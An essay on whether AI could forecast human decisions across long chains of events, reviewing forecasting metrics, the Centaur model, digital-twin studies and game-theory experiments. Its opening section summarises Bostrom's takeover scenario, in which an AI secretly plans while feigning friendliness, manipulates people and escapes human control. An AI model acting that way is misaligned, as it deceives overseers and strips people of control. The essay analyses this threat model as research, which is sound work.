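# Whether AI can predict human decisions over long chains of events, and what that would mean for its strategic power

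## What the claim says and the ideas needed to test it

Some arguments about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) depend on the assumption that a capable enough system could predict how people will act over a long chain of events and plan around them. An event chain, such as a coup or the passage of a law, is a sequence in which each step depends on earlier ones and at least some of the steps are human decisions. The assumption matters because this foresight would increase a system's strategic power, meaning its ability to achieve its goals when capable opponents are trying to stop it. A machine that knew more chemistry than any human could still lose to a government that can cut off its electricity, but it might not lose if it could predict what the government would do.

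The main statement of the idea is in *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses the title word to mean an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every domain that matters. He lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help such a system take control of the world: intelligence amplification (improving its own mind), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing and social manipulation bear most directly on human behaviour. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, a system could use strategizing to achieve distant goals and overcome opposition, and social manipulation to escape human control, get support and encourage the courses of action it favours. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of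 civilization, so a system slightly better than the best diplomat would not qualify.

Strategic planning and manipulation both involve prediction. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019), which paraphrases Bostrom's list, groups forecasting with strategic planning, and social and psychological modelling with manipulation. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the system first improves itself, then secretly makes a robust long-term plan while pretending to be friendly, and finally acts openly. It needs foresight because the plan has to keep working as people react to it.

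Later work on AI risk divides the same idea into parts. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. Its entry on deception includes accurately predicting how a lie will affect a human. Its entry on "political strategy" covers the social modelling and planning an actor needs to gain influence among many other actors, and "long-horizon planning" includes the ability to adapt when adversaries interfere. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a path from careful planning, to influence over society through manipulation, bribery and hacking, to humanity's disempowerment. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), a paper on building forecasting systems, also acknowledges that progress in predicting events would contribute to better planning.

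Many people reject the assumption or doubt that it matters much. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue that the real world is too chaotic for elaborate long-range strategies to be worthwhile. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, think some important human behaviour is probably unpredictable for any intelligence. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which treats AI as a "normal technology" like electricity, predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

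### Six steps

The claim "It could foresee what we will do" covers at least six different abilities, which an invented case helps to distinguish. Suppose an AI system is trying to get a law repealed, and the minister in charge opposes repeal.

1. Predict one person's choice. Will the minister resign if a newspaper prints a damaging story about her?
2. Predict people who interact. Her decision depends on whether she expects her colleagues to defend her, and theirs depends on whether they expect her to go anyway.
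3. Link the predictions into a chain. If she resigns, someone appoints a successor, the successor picks advisers, and parliament votes eight months later. Each forecast starts from the output of the one before.
4. Predict responses to one's own actions. Ministers who face damaging stories are often in trouble already, so the share of them who resign overstates what a planted story would do to a secure one. Someone may also trace the plant.
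5. Choose a plan. The system has to compare the actions open to it by where they lead, including where they lead when a forecast turns out wrong.
6. Gain power from the plan. The minister's side has forecasts of its own, along with allies, lawyers and police, and the system needs the means to carry the plan out.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that evidence for one step in a pathway to catastrophe does not automatically support the other steps, and the same applies here. Shevlane and colleagues illustrate political strategy with a model that scores highly in forecasting competitions on world affairs. Such a score would be evidence of strategic skill, since it is hard to plan around events one cannot anticipate. But competitors forecast events without trying to influence them. The score therefore measures very little of the model's ability to predict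 how people would respond to its own actions, and none of its ability to benefit from those predictions.

In a review of Bostrom's book quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing humans to a human facing a mouse. Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant facing a mouse, since an elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse but not correspondingly more power over the world.

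### Exact prediction, better odds, and winning anyway

People who argue about AI foresight are often arguing about different claims.

One version of the claim is that a superintelligence could predict human affairs exactly. Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic statement of this idea in 1814, when he imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and for which nothing would be uncertain. Heninger and Johnson see Laplace's idea as a source of the belief that superintelligence would have almost unlimited power, and they answer it with chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny uncertainties grow exponentially. This version is the easiest to attack, but refuting it doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could take power, because a plan to do so does not obviously require exact prediction.

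A more modest claim is that AI could estimate probabilities better than humans do. Where the best human analysts put the chance of a resignation at 55%, the system would put it at 70%, and over many such cases 70% would be closer to the actual frequency. Even then, about three in ten of those resignations would not happen. Heninger and Johnson allow for this kind of advantage. They write that in simple chaotic systems one can often predict the statistics of the motion reliably even when the particular path is unpredictable, and that a superintelligence could do this better than humans, though in messier systems the statistics themselves can shift unpredictably. Better probabilities are most useful to a planner who can make many bets and survive the losing ones. They help much less when a plan depends on a single irreversible gamble.

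The third claim is that a system could win without detailed prediction. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with the chess program Stockfish. A human cannot predict Stockfish's moves, yet can easily predict that Stockfish will win. That example concerns what humans can foresee about the machine, but Stockfish doesn't need to know which move its human opponent will choose either. Barak and Edelman describe a queen sacrifice that is correct because there is a countermove to every possible reply, and to every reply after that, so the player doesn't need to guess which one the opponent will choose.

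Politics and war may not allow plans of this kind, because unlike chess, they don't have fixed rules or let both sides see everything. The distinction still affects what a finding proves. If researchers showed that nobody can forecast elections two years ahead better than chance, that would rule out exact prediction and limit how good the probabilities could get. It would only slightly weaken the idea that a system could win by preparing for either result.

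### Scoring a forecast

The claim about better probabilities is the one that experiments can test most directly, and the tests need some vocabulary.

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 1. A single outcome can hardly prove such a forecast wrong, since events with a probability of 0.8 fail to happen a fifth of the time. A forecaster is calibrated if, over many forecasts, the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 80% of the events given a 0.8 occur.

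Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If 30 of every 100 governments of a certain type fall within a year, the base rate, which is the frequency of an event in a class of similar cases, is 0.3. Someone who answers 0.3 for every government is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which ones will fall. A forecast is useful when it is more accurate than predicting the base rate, and the forecast horizon is how far ahead that remains true.

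The Brier score captures both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast for question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Forecasting 0.5 for every question scores 0.25.

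In the governments example, the person who always answers 0.3 has an expected score of 0.21. Suppose a rival can identify the quarter of governments that each have a 0.9 chance of falling, and the rest each have a 0.1 chance. The rival's forecasts also average 0.3 and are also calibrated, but their expected score is 0.09.

The Brier score squares errors so that forecasters do best by reporting the probabilities they believe. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another page on the site of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, shows that a cruder rule, which rewards forecasters by the probability they placed on the correct answer, encourages exaggeration. Under that rule, someone who believes an event is 80% likely earns 0.8 on average by claiming certainty, but only 0.68 by truthfully reporting 80% and 20%. (The page gives 0.64, which leaves out the 0.04 earned when the less likely answer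 is correct.) Under the Brier score, the same person expects a penalty of 0.20 for claiming certainty and 0.16 for reporting truthfully. Yudkowsky and Soares favour a logarithmic score, which also rewards honesty and gives the same total whether two questions are scored separately or as a single combined question.

### The error that nobody can remove

If an event's true probability is 0.7, given everything that anyone can currently know, a perfect forecaster predicts 0.7. The score is 0.09 if the event happens, which it does seven times in ten, and 0.49 otherwise. Even a perfect forecaster therefore has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, not zero.

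More generally, if the true probability is $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the expected score is

$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The left-hand term is the forecaster's error, which more skill can reduce to zero. The right-hand term is irreducible error, which even the best possible predictor would make with the information available. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) makes a similar distinction between irreducible error and "learning error".

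On questions like this one, a forecaster who knows nothing and says 0.5 expects a score of 0.25, and a perfect forecaster expects 0.21, a difference of only 0.04. A small gap between an AI's score and a human's can therefore reflect a large difference in skill. Scores from different sets of questions can't be compared at all, because 0.21 is the best expected score on questions like this one but a poor score on near-certain ones, such as whether the sun will rise.

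It is unclear how much of the error in predicting human affairs is irreducible. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016) contrasts the return of a comet with the roll of a die. If social events are more like the die, even a perfect prediction is only a probability, and no extra information or better modelling will remove the error on individual outcomes. In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2024) object to treating the limit as a fixed property of the world. They argue that statements about predictability depend entirely on the information one has.

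Suppose the 0.7 event is a mixture of two equally common kinds of case, one with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.5, and a private conversation would reveal which kind this is. For a forecaster who hears the conversation, the lowest expected score falls from 0.21 to 0.17, the average of 0.09 and 0.25. The score falls because the forecaster knows more, even though the world is no less random.

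So a predictor can improve by making better use of the facts it has or by getting more of them, and intelligence helps most obviously with the first. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) uses this difference to argue against Bostrom. It treats social manipulation as partly a prediction task, and says that how well a system predicts depends on how accurately and how fast it computes, what it assumed at the start, and what data it has. Accuracy and speed have hard limits, a system cannot improve its starting assumptions by reasoning alone, and data has to come from outside. In the example, thinking harder about the same facts can bring a forecaster down to 0.21 but not to 0.17.

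Benthall's argument is sound, but it limits a system that only reasons more than one that can also act. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that good prediction often takes planning, because someone has to design the experiment and collect the result. A system with access to people's messages, or permission to question them, can gather more information. But some of the information it would need does not exist yet, as when the minister's decision will depend on a conversation she has next March.

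It also matters how close human forecasters already are to the lowest possible error. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay bases its prediction about geopolitical forecasting on the view that this irreducible error is high and that human forecasters are already near it. If so, a superintelligence with the same information could improve on them very little. If human error is well above that limit, a machine could forecast better than people using only public facts.

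## Predicting what one person will choose

Psychologists have spent decades recording small choices that many people make under the same conditions, such as which of two slot machines to play next. These choices are not much like a minister's decision whether to resign, but having so many people face the same choice lets researchers measure how well a model predicts it, and sometimes estimate the best that any model could do.

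### Training a model on recorded choices

The best-known model of this kind is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They started with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model (LLM), which is an AI system that learns from text to give a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a passage. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower set of texts) on Psych-101, a dataset of transcripts from 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices.

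Each transcript covers one participant's whole session. In one experiment, for example, participants learn which kinds of tree grow best in two gardens. The transcript gives the instructions, a tree's leafiness and branchiness, the key the participant pressed to reject it, and the 50 points that planting it would have earned, then moves on to the next tree. The model takes everything up to the next key press as input and outputs a probability for each key.

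Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the key the person pressed. The researchers scored only the key presses, so training did not reward Centaur for reciting instructions. They left Llama's own parameters (the numbers that determine its output) unchanged and trained a set of extra ones, 0.15% as many. This took about five days on a single processor.

The researchers measured error with a version of the logarithmic score that Yudkowsky and Soares favour, in which lower is better:

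$$\text{error} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. A probability of 0.8 on the chosen key adds 0.22 to the sum, 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.1 adds 2.30.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made (an average error of 0.44), compared with 56% for the original Llama (0.58) and 57% for a set of specialised models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment (0.56). These percentages are geometric averages. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. Part of its lead may come from the set-up, because each specialised model had to use the same parameters for everyone and couldn't adjust to an unusually cautious or impulsive person, while Centaur could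 pick up such habits from the earlier choices in the transcript.

Predicting new participants in familiar experiments is a fairly easy test, so the team also tried experiments that were missing from the training data. One kept a familiar task but changed its story from spaceships to magic carpets. Centaur's error was 0.51 and the specialised model's was 0.61. Another added a third option to a two-option task. The gap was wider there, with errors of 0.42 for Centaur and 0.98 for the specialised model, mostly because the specialised model transferred so badly. The team had also deliberately kept logical reasoning problems out of the training data. On a set of these based on the American law school entrance test, Centaur's error was 1.65 and Llama's was 1.92.

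In all these tests, Centaur predicted each choice from the real choices before it. Simulating a whole session is harder. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) found that some simulated runs failed to adapt when the rewards changed.

Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes Centaur as up to 64% accurate across a series of experiments, but that figure comes from one study of four economic games. Participants in the study had to guess the choices of another player, who was either a person or an artificial agent with matching statistics. When Centaur took the participants' place, it guessed people's choices correctly 64% of the time and the artificial agent's 35% of the time. Real participants had shown the same pattern. The 64% therefore measures Centaur's accuracy on one guessing task, and it matches the average probability above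 only by coincidence.

### What Centaur's predictions depend on

People often repeat their last choice or alternate, so a model could beat chance using only this pattern, without any information about the task. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. Centaur still outperformed the specialised models when they left out the psychological task altogether. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when they removed the history of choices.

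Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks where Centaur had fitted people best. They tried three changes:

1. They deleted the instructions but kept the record of each trial.
2. They deleted everything except the choices.
3. They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J at every choice, whatever the surrounding text. (Live Science gives the wording as "Please choose option A", which is not what the paper used.)

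A model that followed the false instruction to always pick J would predict people badly. Centaur didn't follow it, and still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, as it did with no instructions. Given only the choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

The false order is better evidence about whether Centaur follows instructions than about whether it can forecast. The transcripts still showed participants pressing other keys, so a sensible human forecaster would also have concluded that the order had no effect on them. The choices-only test is more damaging because it shows that on two tasks Centaur could win without any information about what people were choosing between. But Centaur predicted people best with the original text on every task, so it was using at least some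 of the information Liu and Ding removed. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that four tasks don't refute the wider programme, but that the critics had done enough to shift the burden of proof. The Centaur team had not answered the outlet's questions by publication.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, later ran a much broader test. It used smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101, and did not include Centaur itself. They removed information from 27 experiments in stages and measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained. Without the instructions, 84% remained. When they also replaced the details of what participants saw and earned with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", the models did worse than random guessing. On average, then, the history of choices can't account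 for the models' success, although Oh and Gobet confirm that it accounts for much of it on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined.

Scores below chance are a little suspicious, though, because a model that only lacked information could guess and score at about chance. The lower scores suggest that the models also did badly because the altered transcripts looked like nothing in their training data. If so, the test overstates how much the models normally rely on the missing details.

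If the only goal is to forecast, a habit is as useful as any other clue until the situation changes and the habit no longer applies. If the minister has never faced a damaging story before, there are no similar choices to extrapolate from.

Other critics complain that Centaur predicts without explaining. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model has none of the basic limits of human cognition, and so behaves in wildly implausible ways when an experiment is changed in simple ways or the instructions are absurd. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one standard learning task, other language models that were given a description of the task but not trained on it fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. Marcel Binz, Centaur's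 lead author, conceded part of this from the start, telling The New York Times (2025) that the system did not yet point to a new theory of the mind.

A theory of the mind is useful to a planner because it can indicate when a pattern in people's behavior will stop holding. This matters because a planner who acts on people is likely to put them in situations that the training data doesn't cover.

### How much of a choice is predictable

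An error of 0.44 is hard to interpret without knowing the lowest error anyone could reach. Fudenberg, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, proposed a measure that takes this into account:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{naive error} - \text{model error}}{\text{naive error} - \text{irreducible error}}$$

The naive error is the error of a simple baseline, such as random guessing. A model that does no better than the baseline has a completeness of 0, and one that predicts as well as the available information allows has a completeness of 1.

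Suppose the baseline's Brier score is 0.25, the model's is 0.22 and the irreducible error is 0.21. Completeness is then 0.03 / 0.04, or 75%. On a different problem, the baseline might again score 0.25 and the model 0.15, with an irreducible error of 0.05. This model makes much smaller errors, but its completeness is only 0.10 / 0.20, or 50%. A better model could lower the score by up to 0.10 on the second problem, but by at most 0.01 on the first.

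To estimate the irreducible error, researchers need many instances of the same situation. If 10,000 people choose between the same two lotteries and 70% take the safer one, the best forecast for another person from the same population, about whom nothing else is known, is close to 0.7, which puts the irreducible error at about 0.21. Political crises don't repeat under identical conditions, so completeness is a useful idea but can't be calculated directly for the choices that matter most in politics. In the laboratory, Fudenberg and colleagues found large differences in the completeness of existing theories of how people price lotteries, make their first move in a game and invent random-looking sequences.

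The limit also changes when a forecaster learns more about the person. The Centaur team estimated a ceiling on performance for two experiments, and Centaur far exceeded it because the estimate treated every choice as isolated, while Centaur had the participant's other answers. When the team made Centaur predict each choice in isolation, it got only about halfway to the ceiling, roughly level with the specialised models. One would expect this from Yan and Rahal's argument.

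Oh and Gobet's results give some reason to doubt that a more capable predictor would do better in familiar settings, though arguments about superintelligence assume it would. The largest of the eight models in their main comparison had more than 20 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet all eight had errors between 0.509 and 0.537 on Psych-101 experiments. With suitable training settings, a model with less than 1% of Centaur's parameters matched it. More data of the same kind also helped less and less. Doubling the data reduced their largest model's error by 0.016 the first time and by 0.008 the last time.

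These results are consistent with the models being close to the irreducible error, though Oh and Gobet can't rule out that their training method misses some patterns. But on 18 experiments from outside the training data, errors ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and larger models did better, with no sign of a ceiling. So extra capability seems to help little where the training data already includes thousands of people doing the same thing, and to help more in new situations, which are closer to what a political planner would face.

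Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, took the trend towards small models further by building one from a handful of psychological principles, including forgetting and learning from prediction errors. It has about 100,000 times fewer parameters than Centaur, but predicted new sessions better in 47 of 62 studies. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the small model had trained on Psych-201, a newer and broader dataset, and Centaur had not. Still, the small model has no knowledge of the world beyond its experiments, so its performance is hard to attribute to general intelligence.

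Some kinds of training for general ability may even make models worse at predicting people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions or reason. The further training made models worse at predicting participants in almost every direct comparison. In the Qwen family, this decline grew from one generation to the next, even as the base models improved. The paper suggests this happens because developers reward correct answers, while people rely on rules of thumb and make mistakes.

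These losses were small, and the study covered open models well short of the strongest systems of 2026. It also tested only whether a model, continuing a transcript, gave the same answers as a person, which is narrower than foresight. A capable system asked to predict what a person will do might correctly predict a mistake it wouldn't make itself, and this experiment would not detect that.

### Simulating a particular person

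A planner dealing with the minister wants to predict her choices, not the average participant's. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) tried to simulate specific individuals. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. An LLM then received the transcript and answered survey questions as that person would. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, because a simulation can't fairly be expected to match people's answers better than they match their own.

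Participants repeated their own answers about 81% of the time. The simulations matched them about 69% of the time, which is 85% of the participants' own consistency. That 85%, the headline result, includes matches on answers that anyone could have guessed, so it isn't a measure of completeness. If giving every person the most common answer already matched 55% (an invented figure), the simulation would have covered 14 of the 26 points between that crude guess and the person's own consistency, or 54%. Most of the survey was also about attitudes and circumstances, which are easier to learn from an interview than what someone will do under pressure.

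*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions each, meant for building "digital twins", which are LLM simulations of particular people. Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) then put new questions to both the people and their twins in 19 studies. The twins scored about 75% on a measure of how close their answers were to the people's, but simulations given only demographic facts about a person did just as well. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

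These numbers are compatible because an answer near the average is rarely far wrong. A twin that gives average answers can look accurate while revealing almost nothing about how one person differs from another. The detailed personal data did raise the correlation, but 0.2 is still weak. A planner who needs to know whether a particular minister is more stubborn than most would get only weak evidence from the twin.

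The 2026 paper by Binz and colleagues tested the effect of personal details on a larger scale. The Psych-201 dataset contains about 26 million responses from 208,021 people, often with their age, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses or questionnaire results. The researchers added these details as a short interview before each person's transcript and checked whether models then predicted that person's choices better. The effect was close to zero in every model they tried, even in experiments on how behaviour changes with age, where knowing a person's age should have helped.

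One likely reason is that the transcript already contained the person's earlier choices, and a questionnaire score may add little to a record of 50 gambles. The models also had no special training in using such facts. The result therefore counts against the idea that a system could predict someone's behavior just by reading their profile. It is weaker evidence about a system with years of a person's messages.

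A planner would usually need to predict someone's behaviour in one setting from their behaviour in a quite different one. Psych-101 and Psych-201 can't be used to test whether this is possible because, as Oh and Gobet point out, neither follows the same person across experiments.

### Groups are easier than individuals

A model can accurately predict what share of a group will choose an option even if it is often wrong about individuals. Suppose each of 1,000 people independently has a 60% chance of choosing option B. The best guess about any one person is wrong 40% of the time. But the share of the group choosing B will land between 57% and 63% about 95% of the time, because the individual surprises mostly cancel out.

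In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), a team that includes three of Centaur's authors, asked whether Centaur could be useful even though they accept that its behaviour differs from people's in places. An automated system used only choices simulated by Centaur to develop theories of how people choose between two products. The team then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people. When predicting what share of people would pick a product, the better of the two final theories was typically off by about 14 percentage points, compared with about 33 for the better of the two textbook theories the system started from. The team thinks this worked because the simulated choices only had to be accurate enough to show which of two theories was better.

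Binz and Schulz also simulated groups of participants with their small model, and reproduced 50 of the 67 effects that the original studies reported. The model did worst on language and social judgement, where it reproduced 7 of 12. They suspect this is because people bring knowledge from outside the laboratory that the model lacks. LLMs have much more of that knowledge, so larger systems may not share this weakness.

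Someone trying to shift a large electorate can do well with averages, because individual voters' unexpected choices cancel out unless something, such as a scandal, pushes all the voters the same way at once. Averages are much less help when the outcome depends on whether one minister resigns.

### Predicting lives over several years

So far the models have had to predict what someone would do or say next, within minutes or weeks. The Fragile Families Challenge tested prediction over six years. Salganik and colleagues (2020) reported the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The data came from a long-running study of American children born around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. They asked for predictions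 of six outcomes at age 15:

- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- the family's material hardship
- whether the family was evicted
- whether the main caregiver lost a job
- whether the caregiver took part in job training

Teams could train their models on the age-15 results of some families, and the organisers kept the others back for scoring. They used this measure:

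$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the model}}{\text{squared error of predicting the average}}$$

A perfect forecast scores 1, and predicting the training average for every family scores 0. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used modern machine learning. The best scores were about 0.2 for material hardship and school grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The best entries only slightly beat the organisers' simple statistical model, which used just three facts about the mother and an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it.

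This is probably the best single piece of evidence against easy long-range prediction of individual lives. It is hard to interpret, though, because $R^2$ equals completeness only if the irreducible error is zero. A score of 0.05 could mean that the models missed almost all the predictable variation in the data, or that they found almost all of it. Many teams using different methods got similar scores, which favours the second reading. However, 4,242 families are very few for learning complicated patterns among nearly 13,000 variables, so some of the error may come from having too few examples.

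For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, researchers interviewed 40 families from the study and compared what they heard with the models' predictions to find out what the models had missed. Some important facts were never in the surveys, some events came after the data ended, and some patterns would have been hard to learn from a study with so few families. The researchers expect many life outcomes to stay unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

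The Challenge took place in 2017, before modern LLMs, and the teams worked from survey answers. A current system with a family's messages and bank records might recover some of what the surveys missed. But it would still have to forecast six years ahead, and records from when the child was nine would not include later events such as a parent falling ill, an employer closing or the child getting a better teacher.

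## Predicting people who are reasoning about each other

Whether the minister's colleagues defend her depends on whether they expect her to survive. To predict her choice, a forecaster has to know what she expects them to do, which depends on whether she thinks they expect her to survive. A slot machine doesn't pose this problem, because its payout rate is the same whatever the player expects.

Even complete knowledge of what everyone wants may not be enough to predict what they will do. Suppose each of ten colleagues will speak up only if they think most of the others will. All ten will speak up if they expect the others to, and all ten will stay silent if they expect silence. Either way, their expectations turn out to be right. The same people with the same preferences can produce either result, and a rumour could decide which.

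Each of these results is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. One way to predict people who are reasoning about each other is to work out the equilibrium and assume they will reach it. This method fails when there are two equilibria, as here, and often even when there is only one.

### The guessing game

In one well-known experiment, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average. The game is a type of Keynesian beauty contest. In the original version, according to HSE University in Moscow, writing about its own research, players pick the faces they think most other people will find attractive, whatever their own preferences.

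A player with no idea what the others will do might assume that their guesses are spread evenly, with an average of 50, and so guess two-thirds of that, 33.3. But if everyone reasons that far, the average will be 33.3 and the best guess is 22.2. Another step gives 14.8, and after $k$ steps the guess is $50 \times (2/3)^k$, which shrinks towards 0. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. If everyone guessed 30, for example, the target would be 20, and any player could win by guessing slightly lower.

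Yet 0 is usually a bad guess. Suppose that in a large group a fifth of the players guess 50, half guess 33.3 and the rest guess 22.2. The average is 33.3, so the winning number, two-thirds of that, is 22.2, and a player who reasoned all the way to 0 loses to people who stopped after two steps. In a room of game theorists with an average guess of 6, the winning number would be 4. Both groups play by the same rules but differ in how far they reason, and nobody can work that out from the rules.

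When the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins, a player with only one opponent doesn't need to predict the other's guess. The average lies halfway between the two guesses, so the lower guess is always closer to two-thirds of it, and a guess of 0 cannot lose. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, use this two-player version to identify people who reason well about strategy, and note that many people still fail to choose 0. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (2025) describes data in which experts at conferences on decision-making guessed much lower on average than first-year students. In a larger group, a high guess is harder to interpret, because the player may have missed the logic or may have understood it and expected everyone else to miss it.

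### Models of limited reasoning

Behavioural economists have developed several models of how real people play such games.

In a level-k model, level-0 players choose at random or by some fixed rule, without thinking about the other players. Level-1 players choose the best reply to level-0 players, level-2 players choose the best reply to level-1 players, and so on. In the guessing game, players at levels 1, 2 and 3 guess 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8.

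Level-k players assume that everyone else is exactly one step behind them, which is implausible in a large group. In a cognitive hierarchy, players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) fits both kinds of model to guesses by LLMs. It describes the hierarchy with one number, τ (tau), which is higher when players take more steps on average. If τ is 1.5 in the standard version, a two-step player expects 40% of the others to be non-strategic and 60% to take one step. The expected average is then 40, and the best guess is two-thirds of that, or 26.7, compared with 22.2 for a two-step player in the level-k model.

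Both models still assume that people calculate their best reply correctly. Quantal response drops this assumption. People choose better options more often, but they make mistakes, especially when two options are worth nearly the same. For a choice between A and B, the usual formula is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta\,[EU(A) - EU(B)]}}$$

$EU(A)$ is the payoff the player expects from A, given what they believe the other player will do. $\eta$ (eta) measures how closely choices follow payoffs. When $\eta$ is 0, the player chooses between the options at random with equal probability, and when it is very high, the player almost always takes the better option. In a quantal response equilibrium, all the players make mistakes of this kind and correctly anticipate how often the others will make them.

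A sample game from Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, shows how these ideas combine:

| | Other player picks C | Other player picks D |
|---|---|---|
| **You pick A** | You get 17, they get 20 | You get 30, they get 7 |
| **You pick B** | You get 34, they get 2 | You get 15, they get 2 |

A level-1 player treats the other player's options, C and D, as equally likely, expects 23.5 from A and 24.5 from B, and so barely prefers B. A level-2 player also looks at the other player's payoffs, sees that C is never worse for them than D, and expects them to choose C. B is then worth 34 and A only 17.

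Suppose $\eta$ is 0.1 (an invented value). The level-1 player picks B about 52% of the time. The level-2 player picks it about 85% of the time if she is certain of C, but only about 65% if she thinks the other player is as error-prone as she is. So the predicted chance that a player picks B ranges from about 52% to 85%, depending only on what she believes about the other player.

### Ninety thousand first moves

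Zhu and colleagues ran the largest test of these models so far. They generated 2,416 games like the one above, with payoffs between 1 and 50 points, and recorded 93,460 decisions by 4,673 Americans recruited online. Each person played 20 games, with a new opponent every time, and saw no results until the end. One game, picked at random, paid a bonus of up to 50 cents.

The researchers then trained a neural network to take a game's payoffs and predict what share of people would choose each option. They compared it with the standard theories on games they hadn't used to fit any of the models. They used Fudenberg and colleagues' completeness score, but because nobody knows the irreducible error for these games, they set the ceiling at the network's accuracy. The network therefore scores 100% by definition.

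Equilibrium play scored 22%, while a level-1 model with quantal response and some risk aversion scored 82%. A level-2 model that also let players misjudge how error-prone their opponents were reached 86%. A few psychological principles therefore predicted most of what people did, whereas assuming that everyone is rational, and knows that everyone else is, predicted very little of it.

Even 22% flatters the equilibrium. An error table in Zhu and colleagues' 2024 preprint implies that the network typically missed the share of people choosing an option by about 9 percentage points, and the best standard theory by about 13. Answering "50%" for every game missed by about 30, and the equilibrium prediction missed by about 40. It did worse than having no theory, because it often assigned a probability of 0 or 1 to choices that split people fairly evenly. (It gets a positive completeness score because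 the team calculated that one figure from $R^2$ alone.)

The network's predictions were probably close to as accurate as the data allowed. Only about 39 people made each decision, so the observed share would have differed by chance from the true share. By a rough calculation from the same table, a forecaster who knew the true share for every game would still have missed the observed share by 6 or 7 percentage points.

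These forecasts are about groups, though. The same figures imply that someone predicting a single stranger's move from the payoffs alone could not get a Brier score much below 0.17, while always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. The stranger's move is then about as uncertain as an event with a probability of 80%. A forecaster who also knew the player could do better, but Zhu and colleagues set out to study differences between games rather than between people.

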